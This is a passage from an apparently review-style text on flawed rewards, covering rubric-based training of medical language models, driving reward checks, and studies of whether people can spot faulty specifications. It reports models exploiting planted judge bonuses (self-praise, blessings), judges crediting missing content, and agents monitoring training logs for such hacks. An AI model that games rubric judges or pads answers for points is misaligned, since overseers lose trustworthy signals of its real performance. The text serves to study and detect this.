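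### Training on the physicians' own criteria

Fan and Yoon (2026) used HealthBench for training in *MetaRubric*. They trained Qwen3-8B in two runs, each with a different judge, and had three stronger models grade its answers to separate test questions. In both runs, the training reward rose while the grades from the stronger models fell.

The judges are part of the explanation. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it the points.

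To test the judges, Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another language model remove everything that satisfied it. One judge still gave credit 82.0 percent of the time and the other 69.8 percent. The editing model may have left some relevant content behind, but that is unlikely to account for most of the retained credit. If the judge in the earlier editing test made similar errors, that would help explain why deleting the key recommendation lowered the score so little. Grouping criteria can't correct for a judge that gives credit for a missing referral.

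The wording of a criterion also affects what earns credit. Fan and Yoon point out that a vague remark is more likely to earn credit under "considers the patient's location" than under "asks for the patient's location." A physician who writes a criterion for a human grader can rely on the grader to understand its purpose.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria and, separately, on a set of instruction-following tasks. They added 0.5 to the ordinary reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Because they also recorded the ordinary reward without the bonus, they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

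It did so in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. On HealthBench, the model began exploiting blessings at around step 68, the chosen words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460. It exploited features earliest when they already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training was reinforcing them anyway. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. After training, the score was 47.4 without a planted fault and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

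Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model with analysis tools that reads the training logs but is not told about the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the exploit and estimates when it began. Over the six runs, these estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined the logs one step at a time missed the exploit in three of the six runs. However, all the planted faults visibly changed the text, and none was a flaw in the rubric. It is unclear whether the agent would detect a gradual disappearance of emergency referrals.

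HealthBench's criteria apply only to the conversations they were written for, so *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed the physicians' criteria for health-data tasks into 29 general ones. Software grouped similar criteria, and domain experts revised the groups and checked a sample. Models trained with the general criteria scored about as well on the physicians' original rubrics as models trained with conversation-specific criteria written by people, so the general criteria could save experts a great deal of time. But the test conversations, though new to the models, were graded with the same style of checklist. If the physicians' checklists reward padding, a model can score well on new ones by padding its answers. Held-out criteria are more likely to reveal a flaw when they test for something different, as the consensus criteria did.

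### A penalty for length

OpenAI's follow-up test, HealthBench Professional, published in April 2026, adjusts scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

Here c is 0.0000294, and the score runs from 0 to 1. The score therefore drops by about 1.5 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and rises slightly for answers shorter than 2,000 characters. The 10,890-character reply about the baby's fever would have lost 26 points.

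The adjustment can change a model's score considerably. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical fine-tuning raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points and lengthened its average answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After the adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points.

As part of a training reward, the penalty would discourage text that meets no criterion, but it wouldn't stop compensation. In a checklist of 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth 3.3 points. A 500-character paragraph that meets one more criterion still gains about 1.9 points after the penalty, whether or not the answer contains the referral. For HealthBench's hardest questions, the KMed report uses a larger c of 0.0000784, which deducts 3.9 points for the same paragraph. That would remove the incentive to add it, but also the incentive to add useful paragraphs.

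Developers have already begun to tune their systems to the scoring formula. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made up of several language models, reports that adding a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters to the system's instructions cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Its developers had found that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out important content.

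### An expert rubric that passed independent checks

Training with expert rubrics can also improve a model on measures unrelated to the rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model at the investment firm Vanguard to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers used these explanations to write a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the query keeps the names and dates in the question. Before training, they checked the judge's scores against expert grades they had set aside.

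The rubric made up between 15 and 45 percent of the reward, and the rest directly measured whether the search found the answer. The trained model's queries put the answer among the top three results 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent for both the original questions and a model trained without the rubric. Bansal and colleagues then had a separate model answer the questions from the search results, and two judges who never saw the rubric rated the answers. The average rating rose from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but both judges rated every version trained with the rubric above the version trained without it.

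The experiment used a public set of general-knowledge questions, so it didn't test the experts' knowledge of finance. The task also leaves little room for padding, because the model writes a single search query and the reward falls if the query is longer than 240 characters.

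## Driving rewards checked on paper

The editing tests for medical checklists need a judge and a set of answers. A reward written as a formula is simpler to check, because a reviewer can calculate its value for a few imagined outcomes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* did this for published rewards for self-driving cars. Bradley Knox and four colleagues from Bosch, Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin released the study in 2021 and published a journal version in 2023.

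The study covers 19 papers, including all those on the subject that Knox and colleagues could find in leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers who designed it.

### The eight checks

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of for results, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | Clearly in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
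| 2. Does it rank two outcomes in the opposite order from nearly everyone? | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Does it accept more risk than people do? | All 9 do |
| 4. Do trained agents behave badly in ways that the reward encourages? | One mild case |
| 5. Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| 6. Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| 7. Did the designers tune it by watching the agents they trained? | All 8 teams that described their methods |
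| 8. Does the paper omit part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an episode? | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 reveals a fault. Checks 5 to 8 only give warnings.

Most of the driving habits that earned or lost points under check 1 sound sensible. Some rewards penalised leaving the centre of the lane or changing lanes, and one penalised having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes gives the car a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that the team reconstructed had such terms, but only two of the eight acknowledged using them. One of those two discussed the harm to a car in a racing game, which always tried to stay in the middle of the track and so missed the fastest line. This is also the mild case under check 4.

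The lack of worse loopholes is weak evidence that the original rewards were sound. Knox and colleagues point out that designers who tune by trial and error would probably notice a disastrous loophole and remove it before publishing. A reward tuned this way to suit one learning algorithm may also work badly with another.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), a later review, gives some idea of how often rewards fail check 5. It lists nine driving papers whose rewards ignore passengers' comfort, and reports that the rewards it covers consistently ignore fuel and other costs. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

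### A crash or a parked car

For check 2, Knox and colleagues needed two outcomes that almost anyone would rank the same way. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never moves. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, because the tenth came from a task in which collisions seemed impossible. The table shows seven of the nine, and the totals depend on assumptions about speed and distance.

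| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout driving | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersections with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

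(The study prints −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash. That figure seems to leave out the car's speed, and the study's own later result requires −2,342.)

Only LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward rank the parked car above the crash. The other rewards rank the crash higher, including the two missing from the table, which are for the racing game and highway driving.

Most of the failures occur because the car earns points for speed or distance at every step and the crash penalty is small by comparison. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting another vehicle, but at 60 kilometres per hour the car earns that back in a sixth of a second. The car loses ten times as many points for one second in the oncoming lane as for the collision. In the CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the car loses 0.00002 points for being completely wrecked and earns 1 for each metre of progress.

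### The crash rate a reward accepts

Ranking a crash below staying parked is a very low bar, so check 3 measures how much risk a reward accepts. It compares a certain outcome, such as staying parked, with a gamble between success and a crash. If p is the chance of success, the two are worth the same when

p × success + (1 − p) × crash = staying parked

A hypothetical reward function gives +10 for a successful trip, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p = 100(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward even if almost one trip in eleven ends in a crash.

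Dividing p by 1 − p gives the number of successful trips per crash, here ten. Knox and colleagues add half a trip for the trip that ended in the crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, a crash every 105 kilometres is acceptable under the invented reward.

The same calculation for the intersection reward gives a threshold of one crash in six trips, or one every 0.11 kilometres, because each trip is only about 20 metres long. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting here. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the intersection team used in training, the threshold would be about one crash in eight trips, so discounting doesn't fix this reward. For LeTS-Drive, the threshold is one crash in 26 trips, or about one per kilometre. The other seven rewards have no threshold, since they favour driving even if every trip ends in a crash.

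For comparison, Knox and colleagues used crashes reported to the police in the United States. They estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's usual rate by 37. The strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, would still accept 2,000 times as many crashes as that. These figures imply roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres for the drunk teenagers and one per 75,000 for teenagers in general. Police reports miss many minor collisions, but hardly enough to explain a gap of this size. (The racing game is an exception, because nobody expects it to meet road-safety standards.)

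The invented reward would need a crash penalty of about −75,000 to require a car to drive as safely as a teenager ordinarily does. Few people would choose such a number by intuition. A regulator might have a much better idea of how many kilometres a car should travel per crash, and the formula converts that distance into a penalty.

Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing the whole reward in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, at $11.6 million. If a successful trip is worth $20 and nothing else counts, one death cancels out 580,000 successful trips.

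The result also depends on whether "staying parked" means sitting in the running simulation or never being sent out. LeTS-Drive gives no positive rewards, and a car parked in the simulation loses 120 points because the clock keeps running. If a car that was never sent out scored 0, staying home would beat even a successful trip. Under the intersection reward, if staying home scored 0, driving would break even with it at about one crash in 14 trips.

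### Small penalties and blocked roads

A designer may have good reason to keep the crash penalty small during training. An agent crashes often early in training, so under a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked instead of learning to drive. Laurent and colleagues gave a similar warning about trains that never enter the map. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves.

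A reward that fails check 3 may also do no visible harm. All nine rewards score a successful trip higher than a crash, so an agent that can drive safely still has a reason to do so. The fault matters most when the agent has no good option. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road, and the car may lose fewer points by crashing into it than by waiting.

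Like the insulin reward, the roundabout reward can favour ending the episode. Waiting loses 1 point per second, while a collision loses 10 and ends the episode. If the obstacle never moves, a crash scores better than waiting for more than about ten seconds. Driving out of the lane would score better still, because it also ends the episode but loses only 1 point.

### Using the checks on an expert's score

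Researchers wrote the rewards in these papers, and there is no indication in the study that driving instructors or traffic police helped. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often experts' scores are flawed. An experienced driver might never score a crash above staying parked, but could still misjudge how a penalty compares with the points for a whole trip.

The checks themselves apply to any points table. Here is an invented one for dispatching a rescue helicopter.

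| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient reaches hospital | +50 |
| Each minute in the air | −1 |
| Crew declines the call | −10 |
| Helicopter lost | −500 |

For check 2, a pilot could compare a successful 70-minute rescue with declining the call. The rescue scores 50 − 70 = −20 points, less than the −10 for declining. An agent trained on this table would refuse every call that needs more than an hour in the air. The pilot could then raise the points for a rescue or reduce the penalty for flying time.

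In a 40-minute rescue used for check 3, success scores 10 and losing the helicopter halfway scores −520. Flying therefore scores better on average than declining if fewer than about 4 percent of flights end in a loss. A chief pilot who would accept at most one loss in 100,000 such flights would need a penalty of about 2 million points, or a separate rule that forbids dangerous flights.

Neither check requires the pilot to know how training works, but someone has to choose a comparison that can reveal a problem. A 30-minute rescue, for example, would have passed check 2, and the table would not have revealed one.

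### What a formula can't show

Careful reading can also reveal a loophole that nobody has seen an agent use. The reward for the city-driving system with a separate motion planner gives about 7.5 points per second when no other vehicle is within 20 metres, and the agent can choose its own target speed. On an empty road, an agent earns about 550 points for a one-kilometre trip at 60 kilometres per hour and about 1,000 at 30, because the slower trip takes twice as long. Knox and colleagues don't discuss this incentive or report an agent that exploited it.

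Other loopholes depend on facts that are not in the formula, such as the reappearing targets in CoastRunners or the ground that should have been impassable but that the Army's simulated vehicles could cross. Check 4 can find such cases only after training. Knox and colleagues suggest testing a suspected loophole by removing the bad behaviour from a recorded run and calculating whether the total reward falls.

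Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a field as complex as driving. They propose starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations, so that developers can see how the agent responds. This would find more of the faults that depend on the simulator, but it needs a trained agent.

### Reward Reports

Reviewers can't check a reward that developers haven't fully described. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a standard document for describing rewards, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a template. In it, developers record what the system is for, whom it affects, how they built and tested the reward, and when they will review it. They also log changes while the system is in use.

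Two entries directly concern flawed rewards. One is for known cases of reward hacking in the same field, and the other is for oversight metrics, which developers watch but leave out of the reward. These metrics can work like held-out criteria for a language model.

Gilbert and colleagues include four example reports, but none documents the discovery of a flawed reward in a real system. The report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, states that nobody had observed reward hacking. The report on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, leaves several entries blank. The report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 comes closest, noting that users reacted positively only about 4 percent of the time and flagged problems even more rarely, so the feedback could miss many poor answers. This is a useful warning about the data, but the report doesn't identify any behaviour that the reward had encouraged.

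The fourth report describes faults in a hypothetical deployment of a traffic controller at a California freeway exit. In the story, the controller slows diesel vehicles, and the developers label this a failure after residents complain. The report records the fault but did not help anyone find it.

This example also shows how the template could help. The example's reward depends partly on overall traffic speed, in the same simulator where Pan and colleagues' agent parked a car on the ramp to raise average speed. The report doesn't list that exploit among the known failures, but its oversight metrics include the longest time any vehicle spends in the area, which would have quickly revealed a parked car. There seems to be no published case of a Reward Report revealing a flaw in a real reward, perhaps only because few developers have written one.

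### Later uses of the checks

In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues could still find no broad method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks. No later study seems to have applied all eight to a new set of rewards, in driving or elsewhere. Researchers have instead developed individual checks, mainly check 2.

Muslimani and colleagues turned this check into a score for how well a reward's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's. With many comparisons, the score depends less on one well-chosen pair, such as the crash and the parked car. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach from tuning rewards to learning them.

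*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) builds similar checks into the design process. It starts from people's stated objectives, selects reward terms that cover them with little overlap, and searches for weights that match people's preferences between outcomes. If many sets of weights fit, it collects more preferences to narrow the range. This process addresses checks 2 and 6. Its designers hope it will eventually let people with no training in reinforcement learning write rewards themselves.

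All these methods treat people's stated preferences as correct. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their score could mislead designers if a person's stated preferences don't reflect what that person believes.

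## Experiments on whether people can spot a flawed specification

The researchers who devised the eight checks for driving rewards also applied them, so it's unclear how well other people would do with them. Testing this requires specifications with known faults and reviewers who haven't seen them. Several teams have run such experiments with members of the public, specialists in formal logic or reinforcement learning practitioners. There seems to be no published controlled experiment in which clinicians, military officers or transport planners looked for flaws in a reward.

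### Rules for winning a game

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can check rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a machine must do and when. Researchers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

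A logical rule permits or forbids behaviour, while a reward ranks it. The reviewer's question is similar, though, because in both cases she must work out whether an agent could satisfy the specification and still fail at the job. Suppose a robot wins a game by reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. An engineer (in this invented example) writes

G[0,40](distance to opponent > 1) and F[0,40](at the goal)

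G[0,40] means "at every step from 0 to 40" and F[0,40] means "at some step from 0 to 40". The rule requires the robot to stay safe and reach the goal, but the robot can obey it and still lose the game by arriving at step 35.

The 62 participants came from a pool of public volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such languages. The experimenters did not recruit domain experts. Each participant judged 30 rules for a game of capture the flag, played on a grid against opponents that never moved. Participants decided whether each rule guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to satisfy, and they earned money for correct answers.

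Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half the rules in the full set guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that a rule guaranteed a win would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants approved rules too readily. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the rule allowed. This is the worst kind of error for someone reviewing rewards, because it lets flawed rewards through.

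Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with participants' scores (0.28). But the 13 participants who knew these methods well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

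### Showing the working

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested ways to make people think harder about each rule. Most of the 55 participants were again members of the public, and this time they chose between two answers, valid or invalid. A control group only judged ten rules, while two other groups also had to draw paths for the robot. To call a rule valid, they drew three winning paths that obeyed it, and to call it invalid, they drew one losing path that obeyed it. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

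| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All three groups beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. (The scores aren't directly comparable with the first study's 45 percent, because that study offered three answers.)

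Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths people drew broke the rules, so some people misread them. But reading a rule correctly wasn't enough to spot its flaw. People who wrongly approved a flawed rule were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. This makes sense because a flawed rule can still allow plenty of winning paths, and drawing three of them would only reassure the reviewer.

One participant thought like an opponent, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still arrive too late. Training tests a reward in a similar way, except that it selects for high scores, whether or not they come from failures. Hurley and colleagues suggest teaching reviewers to look for such cases, and testing people who already do so for a living, such as lawyers and compliance officers. They also say that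 people familiar with the task's field would be a more useful group to study.

### How practitioners tune a reward

Reinforcement learning practitioners usually find flaws in a reward function by training an agent and looking at the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

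Booth and colleagues then watched 30 practitioners at work for an hour each. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Their task was to train an agent that lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many as possible of its 200 steps not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The practitioners chose a training algorithm and its settings, and set the reward for four situations. One of them submitted this table:

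| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy is to stay at the water, drink forever and never eat, even though each line looks reasonable. The agent collects 0.3 points per step, or up to 60 per episode, and never risks the walk back from the food while hungry and thirsty.

Sixteen of the 30 final rewards encoded the wrong task in this sense. Twenty-five of the rewards led to the right policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. A practitioner who tested only the first layout could easily have missed the fault.

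According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed and didn't consider how the points would add up. Of the 30 participants, 83 percent described doing this, and only 30 percent mentioned accumulation. One of those who did warned that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would make it collect points at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

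Domain experts may well make the same mistake, because clinical indices and points tables also score one situation or event at a time. The practitioners had the advantage of knowing how training works, and the task needed no specialist knowledge.

Many final rewards also suited one algorithm better than others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the agent stayed fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 training episodes with the discarded reward, compared with 1,031 steps with the submitted one.

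Changing a single setting can have a similar effect. In a separate computer experiment, agents with the same reward stayed fed about seven times as long with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99. An expert who approves a reward after watching one agent can't assume that another agent with the same reward will behave the same way.

People without training in the subject also struggle to write rewards, but they find them easy to interpret when they can see the behaviour. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked 15 people recruited online to write rewards for simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and 53 percent of the rewards produced the wrong behaviour. Another 15 people saw a finished reward and chose which of three videos matched it, and they were right 91 percent of the time. The finished rewards were all correct, so the test measured whether people understood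 a reward, not whether they would notice a flaw.

### Comparing rankings

The score that Muslimani and colleagues developed for comparing a reward's ranking with a person's is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The person ranks a set of example behaviours, and software ranks them by their total reward and compares the two rankings:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (full agreement).

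Their worked example is the toy driving task with a 50-point crash penalty.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive, with a crash on one trip in ten | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on whether risky driving ranks above staying parked. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

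Increasing the crash penalty to 100 points lowers the risky driver's average to −1 and raises the coefficient to 1. The new reward still favours driving with a crash on one trip in twenty, which averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, but the person never ranked that case. A coefficient of 1 therefore shows only that the reward ranks the examples in the set as the person does. The formula also gives every pair the same weight, so a reversed pair that involves a death lowers the coefficient by the same amount as one about passenger comfort.

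Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning. Participants chose between two ready-made rewards for the same hungry and thirsty agent. With only the rewards and a ranked set of examples, they picked the better reward 65 percent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. Seeing the coefficient raised the success rate to 93 percent, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 95 percent.

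Participants believed the ranking came from a domain expert, but the researchers had generated it from the task's true measure of success, which they also used to decide which reward was better. The experiment therefore shows that practitioners can make good use of a correct ranking, but not whether a physician or an officer would supply one.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned a reward themselves by setting eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. The "domain expert" was one of the paper's authors, who had chosen the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and the total reward of every clip, so they could check each pair by hand even without the coefficient.

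Agents trained on rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the five who didn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it comes from only eleven people. The standard error in the second group was also 20 points, so one of the five rewards must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it saved them little work.

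### Watching trained agents

Lockheed Martin's reviewers judged dogfights from playbacks, but how much a viewer can tell from a recording depends on the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives some evidence of this from simulated robots with rewards written by language models. Two machine-learning researchers who co-wrote the paper watched clips and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's score (0.78) for a robot arm doing jobs such as pressing a button, but the correlation was only 0.36 for robots that help patients.

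One of these robots scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from video, so a nurse watching the clip might have missed this too, unless the developers had shown the force on screen.

The correlation was even lower (0.26) for humanoid robots, but the benchmark seems to be partly at fault. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of its reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much, which showed that the raters had noticed a real flaw in the reward.

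Participants agreed with each other less about whether a robot had acted naturally (0.54) than about whether it had finished the job (0.83). Whether behaviour "looks right" may therefore depend on which expert a developer asks.

### Language models as reviewers

In 2026 several teams used language models to look for flaws in the programs that grade other models' work. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit in which one model read a grading program and wrote answers that the program might grade wrongly. A second model tried to refute these findings, and software then ran the surviving cases through the real grader. In one benchmark of 82 tasks, 27 had a grader that accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. False alarms should be rare because the team counted only faults they had reproduced, but they can't tell from this how many faults the models missed.

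Running the cases seems to help in spotting flaws. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model using judgement alone detected malicious changes to software with 55.4 percent accuracy. Models can also help repair flawed graders. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), weaker models fixed graders that a stronger model had exploited, and most of the fixed graders withstood the stronger model's further attempts.

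A grader may have many flaws that no agent ever exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tried to predict which flaws would be exploited when the grader is a language model. Before training, the researchers measured how often the grader accepted each kind of bad answer and how often the model to be trained already produced it. In three of four test runs, the two rates together predicted which flaw came to dominate. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted it in none of them.

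All these graders check work that is clearly right or wrong, so software can confirm a fault. Running a program cannot show that a head-on gun attack deserves no points. A language model might find the behaviour that a points table rewards most, but someone who knows the field would still have to judge whether it is bad. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of a language model looking for flaws in a scoring rule written by domain experts. The closest is the test of Wang and colleagues' detection agent for medical rubrics, in which the agent looked for faults planted in the judge, not in the physicians' criteria.

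### What each method asks of a domain expert

To review a rule by reading it, an expert has to imagine everything an agent could do under it. If the rule is a reward, she must also work out which behaviour earns the highest total. The logic specialists in Siu and colleagues' study and the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study had relevant training and still made many mistakes. A pilot or physician would know much more about what can go wrong in practice, but probably less about how the points add up.

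An expert can rank examples without knowing logic or discounting, because software does the calculation. She only has to compare specific outcomes, which is closer to her ordinary work. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) offers indirect evidence that specific cases are easier to judge. In some of its tests, students and researchers who knew a related logic decided whether one given sequence of events satisfied a rule. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these people did better than the participants in their own study, who had to consider every possible sequence. But the earlier group also had more training and fewer answers to choose from.

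Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) built a tool based on the same idea. It turns written safety requirements into several candidate formulas, shows the user example sequences to accept or reject, and discards the formulas that conflict with the user's answers. They report that it reduces manual checking by a factor of up to 10.83 compared with earlier methods.

Watching an agent is even easier for the expert, who only has to recognise bad behaviour when it appears. However, developers must first train the agent, and the expert will miss bad behaviour that is rare or not visible on the screen.

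Ji and colleagues' inspection of simulated sepsis patients comes closest to a test with clinicians. It pointed to problems with the reward, the data processing and the sample size. There was no comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much clinical knowledge contributed or how many faults the reviewers missed. Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinicians check every stage of the work, including how the software groups patients, but they didn't test whether this finds more flaws.

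An expert can only reject behaviour she sees, so the choice of examples matters as much as the choice of expert. Muslimani and colleagues take their examples from agents partly trained on different rewards, which can produce behaviour that nobody would think to include. In their small grid world, 12 examples gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. Far more can go wrong in a wargame or a hospital ward, so 12 examples could easily miss the failure that a fully trained agent would find.
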